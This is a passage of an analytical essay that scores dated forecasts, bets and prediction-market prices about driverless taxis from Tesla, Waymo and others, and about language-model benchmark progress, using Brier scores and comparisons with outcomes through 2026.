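| Waymo in Denver, Las Vegas, New York, London, Detroit or Washington by June 30, 2026 | 3% to 10% each, seven weeks | No | 0.01 or less each |
| Waymo in exactly eleven cities on June 30, 2026 | 37%, seven weeks | Unconfirmed | 0.40 if Yes; 0.14 if No |
| Ten-hour driverless trip by the end of 2025 | 3%, two weeks | No | 0.001 |
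| Ten world cities on January 1, 2025 | 73%, one month | Unconfirmed | 0.07 if Yes; 0.53 if No |

Most of the broken promises were Tesla's. Waymo began driverless rides in Dallas on schedule and opened them to everyone five weeks after the contract's deadline. Tesla still had no driverless service in California almost eleven months after its first deadline there.

The pricing errors don't follow the same pattern. Traders heavily discounted Musk's claims about California, and the worst confirmed error in the table is on Waymo, which has a good record of meeting its dates. Excluding Miami, mid-May prices implied about two Waymo launches by June 30, and at most one happened. Traders seem to have trusted Waymo to open its cities and paid too little attention to the rule that invitation-only service doesn't count, which had also made the Tesla contract resolve No a year earlier.

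Dallas is only one lightly traded contract, though, and there are no early prices for Waymo's earlier successes in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami to compare it with. A fuller record might make traders' Waymo forecasts look better, but it would be unlikely to make the 59% chance they gave unsupervised FSD look reasonable. That forecast remains the largest confirmed error on a Tesla deadline six months out.

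## Bets and forecasts made years ahead

Most of the contracts on Tesla and Waymo gave the companies less than a year to launch. Some people had made bets or forecasts with dates much further ahead, before anyone could hail a driverless car. These are a better test of whether people expected driverless cars too soon, because over several years an error about the technology matters more than a dispute about who may sit in the passenger seat.

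### Christiano's ten-city bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He lost, because by the deadline only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified, and he judged that it had first done so in 2022.

The exact wording of the bets made little difference to the outcome. One commenter listed eight cities for Cruise, which is still fewer than ten, and several of those were only plans or guesses. Even San Francisco might not have counted, because both companies had waiting lists there and Cruise served many of its customers only at night, in half the city.

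In April 2016 Christiano put the chance of driverless cars reaching ten cities at 60%, which gave him an expected profit of $20 for every $100 he bet at even odds. He wanted to bet against as many people as he could because he thought they were too confident that the technology's current limitations would last, given that seven years is a long time. He said he wasn't betting for the profit. His estimate fell to between 50% and 60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018, so by then he expected to lose money on the bets he had already made.

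When the deadline passed, he wrote that he should have said 30% to 40% on the same evidence. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Ten cities is a lot, projects usually take longer than people expect, and the experts' skepticism probably reflected real obstacles that they found hard to explain to an outsider. At 30% he would still have been more optimistic than most people he talked to, but he would have lost fewer bets, and at better odds.

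But he also argued that putting his chance of winning at 10% would have been about as unreasonable as putting it at 60%. By 2023 the technology and the regulations were mature enough for companies to deploy cars, so the date of the tenth city depended on things nobody could have predicted in 2016, such as a pandemic that badly hurt ride-hailing.

### Why the outcome doesn't settle the argument

| Forecast | Chance it gave to fewer than ten cities | Brier score |
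| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (April 2016) | 40% | 0.36 |
| 30% to 40% (in hindsight) | 60% to 70% | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 |

Because Christiano lost, the lowest forecast was bound to score best. The 10% forecast scores far better than the others, but a 1% forecast would have scored better still.

His claim is about what the evidence justified in 2016. If the right figure was 35%, the middle of his range, forecasts of 60% and 10% were both 25 points off. Over many questions like this one, each would average a Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.23 for a forecast of 35%. The 60% forecast was worse if the right figure was 30%, and the 10% forecast was worse if it was 40%. So his claim follows from his hindsight estimate, and someone who rejects that estimate has no reason to accept the claim.

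The failure is some evidence against 60%. Someone who initially thought 60%, 35% and 10% equally likely to be the right figure should now give them probabilities of about 21%, 33% and 46%, respectively. This is a real shift toward the skeptics, but more than half the probability remains on the two higher figures. The number of bets makes no difference because they all depended on nearly the same event.

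The date when ten cities had driverless taxis is more informative than the missed deadline. By early August 2026, Waymo had opened its service to everyone in at least eight cities, and Tesla was running driverless cars in two more, Houston and Tampa. Christiano was about three years too early. If the chance of reaching ten cities had been the same every month, someone who gave a 60% chance of reaching them by July 2023 should have given a 13% chance of reaching them in the three years after that. The corresponding figure is 11% for someone who said 35%, and 4% for someone who said 10%. On that assumption, the late arrival favors both of the higher forecasts over 10% by about three to one, which more than cancels the evidence from the missed deadline.

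The assumption is crude, though, because a company has to launch in its first city before its tenth. A skeptic in 2016 could have put the chance of service in ten cities by July 2023 at 10% and still expected it soon afterwards. The outcome is therefore consistent with Christiano's argument but can't prove it.

### What he forecast next

In July 2023 Christiano gave a median estimate of 2.5 years until the public could hail self-driving cars in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He gave 3.5 years for the stricter condition in some of his original bets, which also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He had first posted 2 and 2.5 years but raised both within a minute, and he cited the change as a sign of how unstable his estimates were. He also agreed to bet at even odds again, this time with a deadline of July 2028.

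His median forecast of 2.5 years pointed to January 2026, when Waymo was in five cities. It was only about seven months too early, and a well-calibrated median is too early half the time. He made the forecast three months before Cruise lost its driverless permits in California.

When he returned to the subject in 2026, Waymo's website listed 11 cities, though he suspected that a few still had waiting lists. He estimated Waymo's share of the San Francisco market at around 25%. He concluded that driverless cars had arrived faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but at about the 20th percentile of his own expectations. He presumably meant that he had given about an 80% chance to faster progress.

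### Did experts expect driverless cars too soon?

Christiano disputes the common view that experts were wildly overoptimistic about self-driving cars. Almost everyone he asked thought a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on the technology thought it was crazy. He believes the impression of wild optimism comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. He argues that high valuations are weak evidence of overoptimism, because a modest chance of success can justify them. If a company would be worth $100 billion with working cars and nothing without them, an investor who thinks the cars have a 15% chance of working can sensibly pay $10 billion for it.

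However, three engineers are a tiny sample, and someone looking for people to bet against will naturally remember those who disagreed with him. A survey conducted between 2015 and 2018 that asked self-driving engineers for their forecast dates would be a much better test.

Robohub's *The two cultures of robocars*, an article from that period, partly supports him. It describes a cautious camp of carmakers, which were starting to sell Level 2 systems, working on Level 3 and expecting anything higher only in the far future. Google, in the bolder camp, was going directly to Level 4. Both camps expected deployment to take time, and the feeling at sessions the author attended was that only a modest fraction of cars would be self-driving in the early 2020s.

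Even that modest-sounding forecast was far too optimistic if people meant it literally. The United States has about 260 million cars, so 1% of them would be 2.6 million. In the summer of 2023, Cruise had about 600.

Executives were much more optimistic, and they gave specific dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, reproduces a list of twenty predictions that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen gave dates no later than 2025, and by his count none of those had come true by January 2026, even late. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, had promised fully autonomous cars by 2024. Some companies had withdrawn their predictions before the date arrived.

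If each of the eighteen forecasts had an independent 20% chance of coming true, all of them would fail only about 2% of the time. They weren't independent, since the same technical problems delayed everyone. Brooks also doesn't count cars that get help from remote staff, which may turn a few partial successes into failures. Even allowing for both points, the forecasts look unrealistic.

The state of the industry in 2018 also gave little reason to expect driverless cars within the next few years. According to a forecasting contest described by Good Judgment (2018), no manufacturer held a permit to test cars without a driver in California on July 1 of that year. Audi had not yet begun selling its Traffic Jam Pilot, a system meant to drive by itself in slow highway traffic.

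Musk's forecasts were an extreme case of overoptimism. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years, according to an article that Brooks reproduces. Seven years later, Fortune (2024) cited volunteers' data suggesting that a Tesla with the latest software could drive no more than 125 miles before its driver had to intervene. Musk promised unsupervised FSD for 2025. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025) counted this as the eleventh year in a row that he had predicted the same milestone for the following year.

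Christiano may well be right about engineers, but the overoptimism he blames on headlines and Musk was common among the people running the industry. An engineer who privately gave a project a 20% chance could work for a chief executive who promised it for 2021. The companies' dates would have badly misled anyone who took them as expert forecasts.

### What Metaculus forecasters expected

Metaculus forecasts show what interested outsiders believed. On one of the earliest questions, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), 198 forecasters put the chance at 35%. The most optimistic forecast came a year later, when 336 forecasters on *Will a Self-Driving Car be available for ride service* (Metaculus, 2016) put the chance of a service by the end of 2018 at 66%. The middle half of them gave between 53% and 76%.

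| Event | When forecasting closed | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | 22 months ahead | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Self-driving ride service by the end of 2018 | 22 months ahead | 66% | No | 0.44 |
| Fully autonomous Tesla Autopilot before 2021 | Unconfirmed | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Tesla demonstrates full autonomy by the end of 2021 | Two months ahead | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
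| Self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco on January 1, 2024 | One day ahead | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024 | On the deadline | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The 66% forecast was a serious error, but it could have scored well under a different rule. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) counted Waymo's members-only Early Rider Program and allowed a safety operator anywhere except in the driver's seat. It closed in March 2018 with a ruling that Waymo had launched. Metaculus ruled that no self-driving ride service was available even nine months later. Under a "Yes" ruling, the forecast would have scored 0.12.

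The 127 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Tesla roll out the fully autonomous autopilot feature before 2021?* gave it an 18% chance, which was reasonable for a promise that Musk had made repeatedly. The drop from 66% to 18% suggests that forecasters became more skeptical, or that they trusted Tesla less than they trusted the industry as a whole.

The three 1% forecasts prove very little. *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) stopped taking forecasts two months before the deadline. *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (Metaculus, 2022), which asked about a rush-hour trip across the bay, and *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020), which asked about Las Vegas, stayed open until the end, when anyone could check whether a service existed.

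The Las Vegas event happened, at least in part, about sixteen months late, when Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, opened its service there to the public in September 2025. A new version of the Metaculus question, with a deadline in May 2029, stood at 72% in October 2024 and at 85% after the Zoox launch. Perhaps it wasn't higher because Zoox's rides were free, which arguably means the service wasn't commercial.

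Forecasters were sometimes too pessimistic as well. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* gives a median of October 2022 for the commercial availability of Level 3, with only a 25% chance before late August 2021. Metaculus ruled that it had happened on April 15, 2021. It also ruled that Level 4, the harder grade, had arrived even earlier, in October 2020. A company can offer a Level 4 taxi in a small area it knows well, whereas a carmaker has less control over where its customers drive.

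A much larger error concerned WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company. Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis* shows a median forecast of June 2025 for driverless tests in California. The tests began in April 2021, about four years earlier. Only 13 people had made a forecast, and starting a test is much easier than opening a service, but the error shows that the group did not always expect driverless cars too soon.

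Forecasts about Waymo's expansion were accurate. In October 2024, Metaculus users expected the company's driverless service to be open to the public in 3.73 states on January 1, 2026, according to the page for a question by lbiii. By November 2025, the figure was 4.36, according to the page for a question by isinlorcasens (2020). On January 1, 2026, Waymo served five cities in four states.

One early, unresolved forecast looks much too optimistic. Anthony (2017, *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US*) asked when half of new cars sold in the US would be fully autonomous. When the question closed in January 2020, the median forecast was December 2031. In 2026 nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere, so for the forecast to come true, such cars would have to go from none to half of new sales in about five years.

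The most clearly overoptimistic forecasts on Metaculus date from 2016 and early 2017, when industry executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Later errors were a mix of too optimistic and too pessimistic.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of predicted dates for self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. His premise was that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone first demonstrates it. He later explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) that he was reacting to hype that had led the public to believe, for example, that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs.

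Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the ones about taxis:

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise and Waymo by 2023, but Brooks did not count them |
| The same in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | About ten cities by August 2026, but with dedicated robotaxis |
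| The same in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who had written 2100 in every row would have a perfect record so far. Brooks's success with the 2021, 2025 and 2028 dates therefore shows that he resisted the hype, but not that he was well calibrated.

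Brooks got the ten-city date right, while Christiano, who in 2018 still gave up to a 50% chance of it happening by July 2023, did not. But Brooks may have made a bigger mistake with his 2032 prediction. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted, whereas Christiano was only about three years off.

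Brooks doesn't accept that he was wrong, because Waymo's cars get help from people. He argues that when companies promised self-driving cars in 2017, they meant cars that needed no human input. He had applied the same test to Cruise, after the company admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time. He created a scorecard category for these cases called "hemming and hawing", meaning that the public believes something has arrived but the companies haven't delivered what they promised.

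A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 gave Brooks good evidence that driverless cars still rely on people. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting at intersections blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Brooks also describes gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Paying all these people reduces the savings from not having a driver, which are the main commercial reason for a driverless taxi.

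Needing occasional help is very different from having a driver. In 2025 Brooks cited reports that remote staff advised a car every one to two miles, though the companies don't publish a figure, so this one should be treated with caution. If a car averages 15 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds of advice every two miles, it takes up half a minute of someone's time every eight minutes, and one person could in principle support 16 cars. A power cut overwhelms that arrangement because all the cars need help at once.

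Brooks also says that remote help makes these services "somewhat less" than Level 4, but SAE's standard allows remote assistance at that level. His complaint about pickup and drop-off locations is stronger. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house, so passengers arguably still can't travel between any two places they choose, which is what his 2032 prediction was about.

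In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) accepts services with remote operators, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He still expects to be right, and probably is, because Waymo planned to double its cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to reach 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. But the same concession would remove his main defense of the 2032 prediction, and he can't reasonably count remotely assisted cars only when they don't threaten his forecast.

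Brooks's record on Tesla is also mixed. After Musk talked of a million robotaxis in 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none on December 31 of that year. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that its planned car without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Three weeks later Tesla began carrying the public without safety monitors, and on September 3 it launched that car, the Cybercab, in Austin. Brooks could still dispute whether such a small service is a real one, but his forecast about the car was wrong.

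### The bets that are still open

John Carmack has bet Jeff Atwood $10,000 that major US cities will have Level 5 cars by January 1, 2030. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice, and the two may adjust the sum for inflation. Atwood says he is betting against it because he thinks everyone underestimates how hard full autonomy is.

The bet's terms define Level 5 as performing every driving task in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, with the passenger only choosing a destination. They define "major cities" as "any of the top 10 most populous cities", so one city may be enough. Waymo already serves some of those cities, and its passengers have nothing to do during a ride. To win, Carmack still needs a car that can drive in "all conditions". Brooks noted in January 2026 that none of the ten cities Waymo served or had planned for the year gets more than occasional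 light snow. That May, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

Metaculus forecasts place the arrival of Level 5 close to the bet's deadline. In January 2025, the median forecast on the question *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* was June 2030. That November, it was August 2029. Taken at face value, this change moved Carmack's odds from slightly worse than even to slightly better, though the Metaculus question may not use the bet's definition. In January 2025, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that Level 5 would arrive by October 9, 2026, but it had not arrived by then.

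A Manifold deadline series asks the same thing with stricter conditions. To count in *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, ordinary consumers in both the United States and Europe must be able to buy the car for no more than about $200,000 in 2024 prices. It has to drive as well as a human or better, in all conditions, and not just in selected cities. Saved copies from 2025 give these prices for Level 5 by the end of each year:

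| Date of copy | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Brier score for 2026 if "No" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 31 | 12% | 17% | 32% | 52% | 0.01 |
| April 4 | 23% | 28% | 47% | 69% | 0.05 |
| April 12 | 21% | 43% | 67% | 72% | 0.04 |
| June 26 | 6% | 18% | 31% | 57% | 0.004 |

Prices for the nearer years rose sharply between January and April, then fell sharply by June. Over the whole period, only the 2026 price fell much, from 12% to 6%. The 2027 and 2028 prices ended almost where they began, and the 2030 price rose by five points. Traders had become more skeptical about 2026 but not about the rest of the decade. The June copy dates from four days after Tesla launched its robotaxis with an employee in every car, which may explain some of the fall after April.

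The April prices are not very reliable. About 68 people had traded in the series by then, and the 2027 price jumped 15 points in eight days. In both April copies, the 2029 contract was priced higher than the 2030 one, which makes no sense because anything that happens by the 2029 deadline also happens by the 2030 one. Anyone who noticed could have sold 2029 and bought 2030 for a nearly certain play-money profit.

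June's prices are more coherent but still look high. They imply a 31% to 57% chance that people on two continents will be able to buy a Level 5 car by the end of 2029. Carmack's bet is much easier to win, since it doesn't require Europe, private ownership or a price limit. A trader who believed Manifold's prices should therefore have given him roughly even odds or better. That seems generous for a technology that must handle snow, freeways and every ordinary road by January 2030.

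## Language-model forecasts that came out too low

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have often reached a given level of performance sooner than forecasters expected. Showing this requires a dated forecast and a result to compare it with, because people may have predicted even a fast rise in scores. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI systems.

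### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and the record at the time was 6.9%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The third benchmark tests whether software can recognize what happens in a video, and the fourth tests whether it can correctly classify images altered to fool it.

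| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. They had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until June 2025. Steinhardt, whose group created the MATH benchmark, had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

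Timing made the MATH forecast look worse than it was, but the same forecasters' prediction for the following year was also far too low. The record was still about 7% until Google announced its Minerva model on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. For June 2023, the forecasters had predicted 21%, and the record by then was 69.6%.

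Low effort doesn't explain much of the error either. The average forecaster stood to win only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and its members gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% by *2026*.

Some forecasts made after this surprise were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and somewhat underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within his range. Metaculus users did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, where their median in July 2022 was 72.5% and the result was 86.4%.

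### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

A larger group made forecasts between June and October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events of all kinds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

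| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. No Tesla or Waymo forecast with a confirmed outcome scored as badly.

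The forecasters who expected too little from AI expected too much from climate technology in the same tournament, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

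Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes earlier forecasts by two well-known writers on AI risk for an AI reaching gold level by 2025. Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 16%. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one, though Yudkowsky's may also have been far too low. Christiano had made the opposite error with driverless cars, which he expected too early.

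By 2025 forecasts were much closer. In March, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, although only 15 people had answered. In May, the Manifold market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement was at 82%. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest and gave the AI the same time limits as human competitors, was at about 63%. It had fallen to 44% by July 1, two weeks before the contest, according to a saved Manifold page.

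Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet reached gold level, so traders had reason to hesitate. A researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the gold-level result surprised even many people at OpenAI. If the markets resolved "Yes", as that result suggests they should have, the 82%, 63% and 44% prices have Brier scores of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.31. Only the 44% price would have scored worse than a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, and all three would have been much closer than the 2022 forecasts.

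A trader who foresaw the result could still have lost money on it. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a Polymarket contract with about $1 million in trading, and the last listed trades price "Yes" at a tenth of a cent. The contract's rules relied on two competitions for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, to declare a winner. Yudkowsky had noticed that the Grand Challenge required the software to be made public before the Olympiad began, and called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle". "No" apparently won, although the formal ruling is unconfirmed. The contract's price was a poor guide to what people thought of the technology, much as with Tesla's June 2025 launch.

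### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median of their 421 answers with the results:

| | Start | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
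| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Scores on FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly as forecast. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, even though some respondents had worked from an older starting score of 55%. The Cybench score rose by 47 points, while respondents had expected a rise of 27. Some of them had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

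The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the December figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

These respondents were unusually confident in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If they were roughly right about benchmarks, a panel with more typical views would probably have made forecasts that were too low.

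Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

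This miss is less significant than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 took a version of the test with only 15 hard problems. It solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The problems also change, so later models may score lower on a new set. The forecast will still be too low, since the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

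The panel's next near-miss concerned the 80% time horizon, which the organization METR measures. It is the length of software task, timed by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking how high it would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

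The public's forecast was therefore too low within three weeks. The experts' forecast had not yet been passed, but more than four fifths of the rise they expected by December had already happened. Their forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had just shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months, the record would reach about 5.5 hours by the end of the year.

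The experts weren't the only ones to underestimate progress. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the whole of 2026, and by early March the forecast already looked clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### How large and how consistent the errors are

Steinhardt's first round, the AI Digest survey and the LiveCodeBench Pro question provide ten forecasts of benchmark scores. Eight were too low, three of them only slightly and the other five by 10 to 38 points. The remaining two were too high, by 4 and 7 points. If each forecast had been equally likely to miss in either direction, eight or more would have been too low about 5% of the time.

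That calculation overstates the evidence, because one better model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. The ten forecasts also aren't a random sample, since people are more likely to write about surprises than about forecasts that came true. Even so, all the large errors are in the same direction.

One forecast of when more general AI will arrive moved later in a year when models were beating several benchmark forecasts. Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a specified set of tests, will arrive. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, and the expected wait had grown from about 20 months to about 25. The question is still open, so neither date has been proved wrong, but the forecasters came to think their earlier one was too optimistic.

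After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, one researcher lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He later wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several newer models had exceeded his expectations.

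### The 2022 bet on seven milestones

Most forecasts cover either language models or driverless cars. One bet covered both. In April 2022, a forum post claimed there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded with a list of seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one of them would happen by a set date. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.)

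They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favor for January 1, 2030. One person took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Another took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500. To expect a profit, they needed a better than 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet, but only a better than 25% chance of winning the 2030 one. Matthew Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and was making it because of the odds.

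He changed his mind about the 2026 bet within three months. After Minerva's MATH result, he looked through the problems and found many were simple enough for an ordinary calculation program to solve. He put his chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, so neither bet had an expected profit for him. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet. Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the earlier deadline.

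Barnett had also reviewed the list and regretted nearly all of it. The table compares his view in hindsight with each milestone's status in late 2026.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Easy, since guessing alone scores 25% | Over 90% overall, but unconfirmed for every subject |
| A training run with over 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of hardware | Likely if the computing power used for training kept doubling every six months | Unconfirmed |
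| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Easy, since about 80% of the problems are routine | Almost certainly met |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | A poor test, since faulty programs could pass | Unconfirmed |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought | Gold-level performance in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | Still a good bet | Apparently not met |
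| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's FSD | A bad bet, since the technology was "already quite good" | Not met |

The MMLU figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A high average can include a low score in one subject, so the figure doesn't establish whether that milestone was met. The researcher whom Willison quotes said in July 2025 that models had saturated MATH, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. MATH and the Olympiad result make two milestones met before 2026, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost even if they had waited.

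In September 2024, Manifold users gave the pair a 1.9% chance of winning the 2030 version of the bet, on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. In February 2025, they gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version, which has its own Manifold page.

The Tesla milestone had the opposite result. It required Tesla to publish an error rate that covered every kind of US road and weather and included mistakes that a human driver had prevented. Major mistakes included crashes, gross traffic violations and failures to reach the destination. In 2024, volunteers' data suggested that drivers had to intervene at least once every 125 miles, 800 times as often as the milestone allowed. Not every intervention prevents a major mistake, so the true gap was smaller but still enormous. Tesla's robotaxis may now meet the standard on familiar streets in Texas, where dreev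 counted about one at-fault accident every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. That count leaves out violations and stranded cars, and a service in eight cities can't show how the software would perform elsewhere.

By early 2023 Barnett thought he had been wrong to bet against Tesla's software, but he turned out to be right about the 2026 deadline. He had come to expect faster AI progress in both self-driving and mathematics, and only the progress in mathematics came on time.

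Readers who commented on the offer made similar mistakes. One, who worked with robots, predicted that the dishwasher milestone would not be met by 2030 and that Tesla's probably wouldn't be either. So far he has been right about both, but he also ruled out the MATH and Olympiad milestones by 2030. Another predicted that all seven milestones would be met by 2024, which was too early for the Olympiad, dishwasher and Tesla milestones.

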